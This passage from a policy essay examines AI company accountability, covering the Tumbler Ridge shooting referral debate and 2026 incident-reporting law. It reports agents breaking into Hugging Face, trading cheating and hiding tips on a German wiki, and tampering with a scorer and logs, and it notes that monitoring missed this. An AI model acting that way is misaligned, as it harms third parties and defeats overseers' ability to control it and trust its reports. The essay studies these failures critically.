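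In her letter, dated 16 days after the attack, she wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago". OpenAI therefore seems to have started changing the rule before the attack. If it had rechecked its recent bans against the new criteria, it might have referred this account in time. The bank in the earlier example similarly repaired its data feed but did not correct 550 wrong refusals.

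### After the attack

OpenAI already had a meeting planned with provincial officials for the day after the shooting. The province says the company didn't mention the account at the meeting and asked for a police contact the day after it, according to *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed only that OpenAI had reached out after the attack. By 21 February, the company had publicly confirmed that it had banned the account and discussed a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

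NPR reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that a referral might have led the police to recognise the danger. This is the best argument for a low threshold for referral, because neither OpenAI nor the police had all the warning signs. But the attack happened even though the police had already removed firearms once, so a referral might not have prevented it.

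Canada's ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canadians expected companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", and was disappointed that OpenAI had brought no substantial new measures. The justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wanted a national threshold for referrals. On the day of the meeting, two McGill University researchers urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online platforms, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

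O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In it, she explained the new criteria and promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated system. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon then also asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it. This review would have found any similar cases in OpenAI's files.

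In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The ministers had questioned OpenAI and judged its conduct, which is most of what Bovens requires of a forum. But their requests didn't bind the company, and the only consequence they could threaten was legislation.

### One user in a million

The strongest practical argument against reporting every flag is that false flags could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, about as many as ChatGPT has each week. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one user in a million is planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. The detector would correctly flag 1,080 users and wrongly flag about 120,000.

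There are 1,200 planners, and the detector flags 1,080 of them. It also flags 0.01 per cent of the other 1,199,998,800 users, or about 120,000 people. The share of flags that are right is:

1,080 ÷ (1,080 + 120,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong because harmless users outnumber planners by about a million to one. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million. A company that sent every flag straight to the police would overwhelm them with false reports.

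Human review improves these figures greatly. The table shows the results if staff read all 121,080 flagged conversations and apply one of three hypothetical standards. Under the strict standard, reviewers refer 40 per cent of the planners they see and 0.05 per cent of the harmless people. Under the middle standard they refer 80 and 1 per cent, and under the loose one 95 and 5 per cent.

| | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Referrals that are right | Planners missed |
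|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,080 | 120,000 | 0.9% | 120 |
| Strict review | 432 | 60 | 88% | 768 |
| Middle review | 864 | 1,200 | 42% | 336 |
| Loose review | 1,026 | 6,000 | 15% | 174 |

Requiring a target, a means and a date before making a referral works like the strict standard. Almost every referral is correct, but the company fails to report nearly two-thirds of the users who are planning violence.

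Which standard is best depends on how much worse an attack is than a needless police visit. Let p be the chance that a user is planning violence, q the chance that a referral prevents it, H the harm of an attack and C the harm of a needless visit. A referral does more good than harm if:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

If an attack is 100 times as bad as a needless visit (H = 100), and one referral in four prevents an attack, the company should refer anyone whose probability p of planning an attack is above 1/26, or about 4 per cent. Moving from the strict standard to the middle one adds 432 planners and 1,140 harmless people, so 27 per cent of the extra referrals are right, well above that threshold. Moving from the middle standard to the loose one adds 162 planners and 4,800 harmless people, so only 3.3 per cent of the extra referrals are right, slightly below the threshold. If an attack is 1,000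 times as bad, the loose standard is clearly justified. The calculation doesn't determine the value of H, which is a moral judgement, but it shows that a company can be justified in making referrals that will mostly turn out to be wrong.

The example overstates the reviewers' accuracy because they read the same words that triggered the detector, and the harmless conversations that reach them are the ones that look most like planning. Novelists and people with intrusive thoughts will be over-represented among the users flagged by mistake. The workload does not justify skipping review, since about a dozen people could review 121,080 cases in a year at ten minutes each.

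Few of the relevant figures are public. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the more than 200 referrals it made that quarter. Without knowing how many flags there were, or how many referrals the police found justified, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's standard is strict or loose. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a more precise figure for child safety, listing 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, which American law requires. OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report on violence, with the first due in early 2027.

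### The Tarasoff comparison

In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, and they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

Her parents sued. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should conclude it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the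 public peril begins".

虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, compares AI companies with therapists. The comparison fits OpenAI's position in June 2025 quite well in one way. The company had more than a statistical alarm, because its own staff had read the messages, found them serious enough for a ban and argued about calling the police. A telephone call would have taken little effort. OpenAI was also less bound by confidentiality than a therapist, since its policy already allowed referrals.

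The comparison is weaker on whether the victims could be identified beforehand. Tarasoff was identifiable, but OpenAI's lawyers point out that more than 10,000 of the messages in the Tumbler Ridge case mention neither the school nor any plaintiff. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one. The California court that decided Tarasoff refused to extend the duty to a threat against the public at large. Under that ruling, OpenAI would have had nobody in particular to warn. But the practical reason for the limit is that a warning to everyone is useless, and this doesn't apply to a report to the police, who can visit the person making the threats.

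Therapists also know their patients. They can ask follow-up questions, hear the patient's tone and see the patient again, whereas a reviewer has only text from a stranger who may be writing a horror story. Courts can judge a therapist by professional standards, which do not yet exist for reviewers at AI companies. These differences are a good reason to demand less of a reviewer who sees one ambiguous message, but a weaker reason when a dozen people debated the case.

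A more basic difference is that a therapist doesn't normally help a patient plan violence. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar and helped her plan the shooting, which would be a wrong by OpenAI's product whether or not the company also had a duty to warn. OpenAI replies that the model declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times.

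One referral in Florida shows how the system can work. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on USA Today's reporting. Local officers checked on the woman, who had saved his harassing messages, and arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. However, he had identified his target and said he would act by the end of the month, so the old criteria would probably have caught him too, and the case does not test the looser ones. An officer also noted that the records contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the police could not assess how the product had responded to him.

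### What reporting costs

Users lose privacy long before a referral. Software scans their conversations, and in the example above human reviewers read those of 120,000 harmless people, who may have told the chatbot things they had told nobody else and will probably never know that someone read them. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) quotes court filings in which ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." If so, ChatGPT misled her, because OpenAI's own policy ruled out such secrecy. A company that monitors its users can at least make sure that its product tells them so.

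Over-enforcement can also lead to wrongful police contact. OpenAI has said that it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. The visit can be much worse for a person who is in a mental health crisis or has reason to fear the police. Users who lose a ChatGPT account can appeal to OpenAI, but an appeal can't reverse the effects of a police visit.

The third objection is that surveillance deters people from seeking help. The 虎嗅网 article warns that users may censor themselves, which would hide the risks that monitoring is meant to find. OpenAI tries to limit this by treating self-harm differently from threats to others, and CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes both policies. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn on therapists had raised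 homicides by 5 per cent, perhaps because patients stayed silent or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, and chatbot users may think less about confidentiality than patients do. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

A legal duty could also discourage monitoring, because a company that is liable only for dangers it has noticed can reduce its liability by monitoring less. The Tarasoff court dealt with this by extending the duty to dangers that a therapist should have recognised. A law for AI companies would need something similar, such as a required minimum of monitoring, and that would make some loss of privacy compulsory.

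Companies also have a reason to set the reporting threshold according to who is at risk. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude conversations, and the company gave police users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. These cases aren't equivalent to the one in Tumbler Ridge, because an employer has special duties to its employees and knows exactly whom to protect, but a schoolteacher there might still reasonably ask for the same caution.

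### The lawsuits

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 2 September 2026, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). By December there were more than 30 complaints, which one judge is handling together. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking both damages for costs such as a new school and an order changing how OpenAI deals with conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government.

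OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's view that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. In December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, citing users' right to receive information. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known will be harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had read the flagged user's account and banned it.

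The plaintiffs have secured the release of most of the chat logs, which the Canadian ministers didn't get. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release on 3 December, excluding guidance on weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts disclosure of users' messages. The judge noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province opposed secrecy. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, it would not have prevented OpenAI from calling the police in June 2025.

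The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to make that call. It will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

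## The 2026 OpenAI incidents and the duty to report

The European Union and three American states have passed statutes on when a company must tell regulators that its own systems have misbehaved, so the law is more explicit about this than about when a company must report a user to the police. Two episodes in 2026 tested those statutes. In both, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) went beyond the environments where the company was training or testing them and used other people's websites. OpenAI disclosed one episode the day after it worked out what had happened, but did not disclose the other until outsiders had published it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the company had to report the episodes.

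### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to cut the test off from the internet, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The models reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face and looked there for the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

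| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents have caused, and tests resume after repairs |
| From about 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
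| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before announcing it publicly, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity "internally". That accurately describes the alert of 19 July, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

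The warning from late May is more troubling than the late alert because it hadn't reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen some of the activity weeks earlier.

Küsters, an analyst at the German think tank Centre for European Policy, reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the monitoring designed for such behaviour missed it. He draws on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. Some agents had written in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably not allowed. But it is much easier to find such remarks in the records of a known incident than to flag them among millions of records from ordinary work.

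### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Three investigators spent six days on site. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

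The investigators found that the breach was much larger than people had believed. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than one or two, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They also wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

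OpenAI, however, had set the scope of their investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the company defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the next six days, when agents compromised OpenAI's own research systems. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, pointed out in the same article that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and may not want to jeopardise it.

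Krueger's objection is to the arrangement, and it would hold however fearless these three investigators were. They could question OpenAI and judge its conduct only because OpenAI had let them in, and they could impose no consequences. According to The Decoder, METR itself called on AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and opening the most serious ones to independent investigation of their causes.

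### Anthropic looks through its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its models had done anything similar. Staff reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account of the search, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

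The incidents involved six of the runs, about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company had realised this was untrue.

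Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without the search, probably nobody would have known. But Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and they missed a set of records. While assembling material for METR in August, Anthropic found those records and a fourth incident, from January. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

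### The German wiki

OpenAI's other incident began before the Hugging Face breach but became public after it. In late May, OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. They soon used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. According to a timeline by Willison, a human moderator noticed the clutter on 2 June and cleaned it up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

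Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They gave their report to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter quote two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it secret. Other sources told them that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

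The next day OpenAI explained its silence in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had classified the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions. It wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications. It considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already shared. It had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which the established procedure is to work with the victim and then tell the public. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework within weeks.

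So who heard about the incident depended on how it was labelled. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders, but that is the term used in the American state laws, which define it very narrowly.

It isn't clear when OpenAI first knew about the agents. The researchers found that the agents' activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI found the agents in June, and the failure was in not telling anyone else. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) may therefore understate both how well the monitoring worked and how much the company was at fault.

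On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't give the date. Fortune reported that by 9 September researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes several accountability duties legally binding. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan or job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk.

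Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 72, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must have a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies with the Act. If the provider finds a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to report to a national authority, investigate, and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the reporting duty the core of the EU's surveillance of AI products.

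A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

1. a person's death or serious harm to their health
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance would narrow the third result to significant interference with rights on a large scale. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance's examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. A bank whose model did that would have to report it, but it would almost certainly not have to report refusing one woman because of her former husband's missed payments, even if the refusal was unjust.

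Another criticism, published in Tech Policy Press, is that the draft guidance assumes an incident is one system failing once. That assumption poorly fits a case in which 1,200 agents pass messages to each other.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to systems classed as high-risk, so a bank or employer has at least another year before it must report anything under them.

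The amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Providers must report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days.

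| | High-risk systems | Most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadline | Article 73 | Code of practice |
| Who receives the report | National authority | AI Office |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

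The reporting period generally starts when the company becomes aware of the problem. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The deadline for the wiki episode depends on what the company knew. If its awareness in June started a 15-day period, that period ended in early July. If OpenAI first understood the episode in late August, it could have filed on time.

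### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Küsters thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. On this reading, the law would be weakest during pre-release testing, when surprises are most likely because companies run their most demanding tests then.

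By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

One of OpenAI's disclosures supports them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI described only the other model as "pre-release". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, neither of Küsters's reasons applies to its part in the breach. But then the duty to report would depend on which models were involved, and a breach by the pre-release model alone might have gone unreported.

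Another argument for coverage is that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately, outside a laboratory, to gather data, whereas OpenAI had planned a simulation and lost control of it.

The Commission suggested a third route when it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as this testing, "might constitute market placement". Even the prototype could then be covered. The Commission said it would assess each incident separately, but Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. He has a point, since a company has to decide within days whether to report and can't wait for the Commission to settle what the law means.

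Even if the Act applies, someone must show that the incident was serious. The breach fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches fairly well, but it fits the Act's four results less well because the known damage was limited. Access to personal data could still qualify as the third result. HSF Kramer concludes that whether the incident was serious depends on consequences that were still under investigation in July.

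The victim's duties are much clearer. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the authority, whether the intruder was a person or a program. So a European company in Hugging Face's position would have known when its report was due, but the developer whose agents broke in could argue that it had no duty to report.

OpenAI notified the EU about both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a cautious company may report an incident it doesn't think it has to report, and the Commission states in its template that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

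### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three laws define the term identically. They differ on other points, such as the reporting deadline, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

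The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws set at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

Nobody was hurt in either of OpenAI's episodes, and no estimate of the damage comes near a billion dollars. That leaves the fourth category, which doesn't require an injury. It applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

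In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might meet the first two conditions. They weren't sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's investigators have since reported that agents tried to trick the program that scored the test and to tamper with logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, so it wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The breach showed that agents can carry out a long attack without human direction, but such an attack is far from one that kills 50 people. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

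The wiki is the better example of deception because the agents exchanged advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, but they were mostly trying to cheat on tests, so it is a weaker example of catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| EU: one of the four serious results | Possible, depending on the data reached | Hard to show |
| EU code: cybersecurity breach | Yes | Doubtful |
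| EU: exemption for research and testing | Disputed, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear, since OpenAI hasn't said which models took part |
| States: death, injury or huge damage | No | No |
| States: deception that shows catastrophic risk | Deception likely, risk doubtful | Deception likely, risk very doubtful |

It is unclear whether the wiki incident was a cybersecurity breach because the facts are in dispute. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking, which OpenAI disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has said which obligation the company filed its report under.

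Other definitions are far wider. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the wiki episode as an incident because it disrupted the management of the site. The monitor's labels are automated and are not the OECD's official view. This standard suits a database, since being listed requires nothing of a company. A legal duty with the same standard would cover every chatbot that filled a forum with junk posts.

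Arnold and Llerena mainly criticise the state laws for requiring a report only if an episode involved deception or showed a greater risk. A company often can't tell whether it did until someone has investigated. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and security failures, whether or not harm has followed. This wouldn't be a heavy burden, since the present laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

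*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records companies should keep for investigators, including records of the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. Without such records, METR's team could not have counted the agents or established what they were trying to do.

### Whether a duty to report discourages candour

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Everywhere else, the public depended on what companies chose to reveal. Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point to Anthropic, which looked for incidents that no victim had noticed and published them within a week. It did so again in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes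 how an Anthropic model, asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself.

The worry is that compulsion would make companies less willing to search. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company 10 (in bad publicity, legal fees and lost customers), and that being caught hiding one costs 30. If r is the chance that outsiders will find out anyway, a company that cares only about cost will disclose when:

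10 < r × 30

A company acting purely on cost would therefore disclose an incident if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. The Hugging Face breach would have been well above that threshold, since the victim had already gone to law enforcement, but the incident involving a dormant German wiki would probably have been below it. OpenAI gives a different reason for treating the two incidents differently, which may be sincere, but a company acting purely on cost would have made the same choices.

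A fine of 70 for concealment would raise the cost of being caught to 100, so the company would disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above one in ten. This is the case for a legal duty. But like a duty to warn the police, it could discourage a company from looking for trouble, here in its old test records. Arnold and Llerena raise a version of this problem: if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or not at all.

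Arnold and Llerena reply that the law should set the minimum, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. They would also make it easier for companies to be candid. Companies could report less urgent incidents at regular intervals, combine some of them anonymously, and send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later. Governments would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

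Voluntary disclosure puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because they attract the most questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts in July, and both have since received requests from Brussels and subpoenas from Washington. Probably the strongest reply to the worry about mandatory reporting is that if every developer had to report, a company would no longer draw attention to itself merely by being honest.

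### Questions from Brussels and Washington

The Commission's first move under its new powers was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies, as MLex reports. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine a company for incomplete answers. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation of an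 incident, as GovAI notes, so much of what the Commission learns still depends on how fully the companies reply.

After the Hugging Face breach, US Congress members Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said that the company refused to answer, Nolan reports. A White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the detailed practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary, according to Hoefer.

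The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more leverage. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its inquiry may reveal what happened in 2026 without requiring anyone to report the next incident. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

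## Whether monitoring can satisfy a duty of accountability

Organisations asked to account for an AI system often point to their monitoring. They may mean that accountability requires monitoring, or that monitoring is enough to provide it. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

### Why accountability needs records

The argument that monitoring is necessary has three steps.

1. An organisation can explain or correct its conduct only if it can find out what it did.
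2. An AI system makes more decisions than any employee could watch or remember.
3. The organisation must therefore record what the system does, and somebody must examine the records.

Complaints can replace only part of what monitoring provides. The woman whose former husband emptied their joint account knew without a monitor that the bank had refused her a loan, and she could alert the bank by complaining. But the bank still needed a record of what had lowered her score to answer her. Some wrongs, such as the unequal delivery of housing ads, produce no complaints and can be found only by counting across many users.

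A court can also hold an organisation to account for having no records. It may infer that missing files would have hurt the organisation's case, and some laws make a company pay for harm whether or not anyone can establish how it happened. An organisation that didn't monitor its system can therefore still face consequences, but it can't give the people harmed the explanation they often want.

Testing a system before release can't replace monitoring it afterwards. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue that developers can't predict many harms, such as invented facts and misuse, and that models that do well in tests can behave unpredictably in use. They want funded, compulsory monitoring alongside reports from users and volunteers. All of this depends on records that reveal what a system is doing. The AI Security Institute's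 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

### Gaming the indicator

A stronger claim is that monitoring is sufficient. On this view, an organisation that measures its conduct against its principles and corrects whatever falls short has done everything accountability requires.

The first difficulty is that people change their behaviour to suit the measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Suppose 250 people over 60 apply to the bank each week and it refuses 100 of them, or 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. The 10-point gap exceeds the bank's limit of 5 and triggers an alarm. The head of lending could re-examine the refusals, or she could invite 36 wealthy pensioners a week to apply for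 loans that she knows the model will approve. Inviting the pensioners would stop the alarm by lowering the refusal rate for older applicants to 100 out of 286, just under 35 per cent, but the bank would still refuse the same 100 people.

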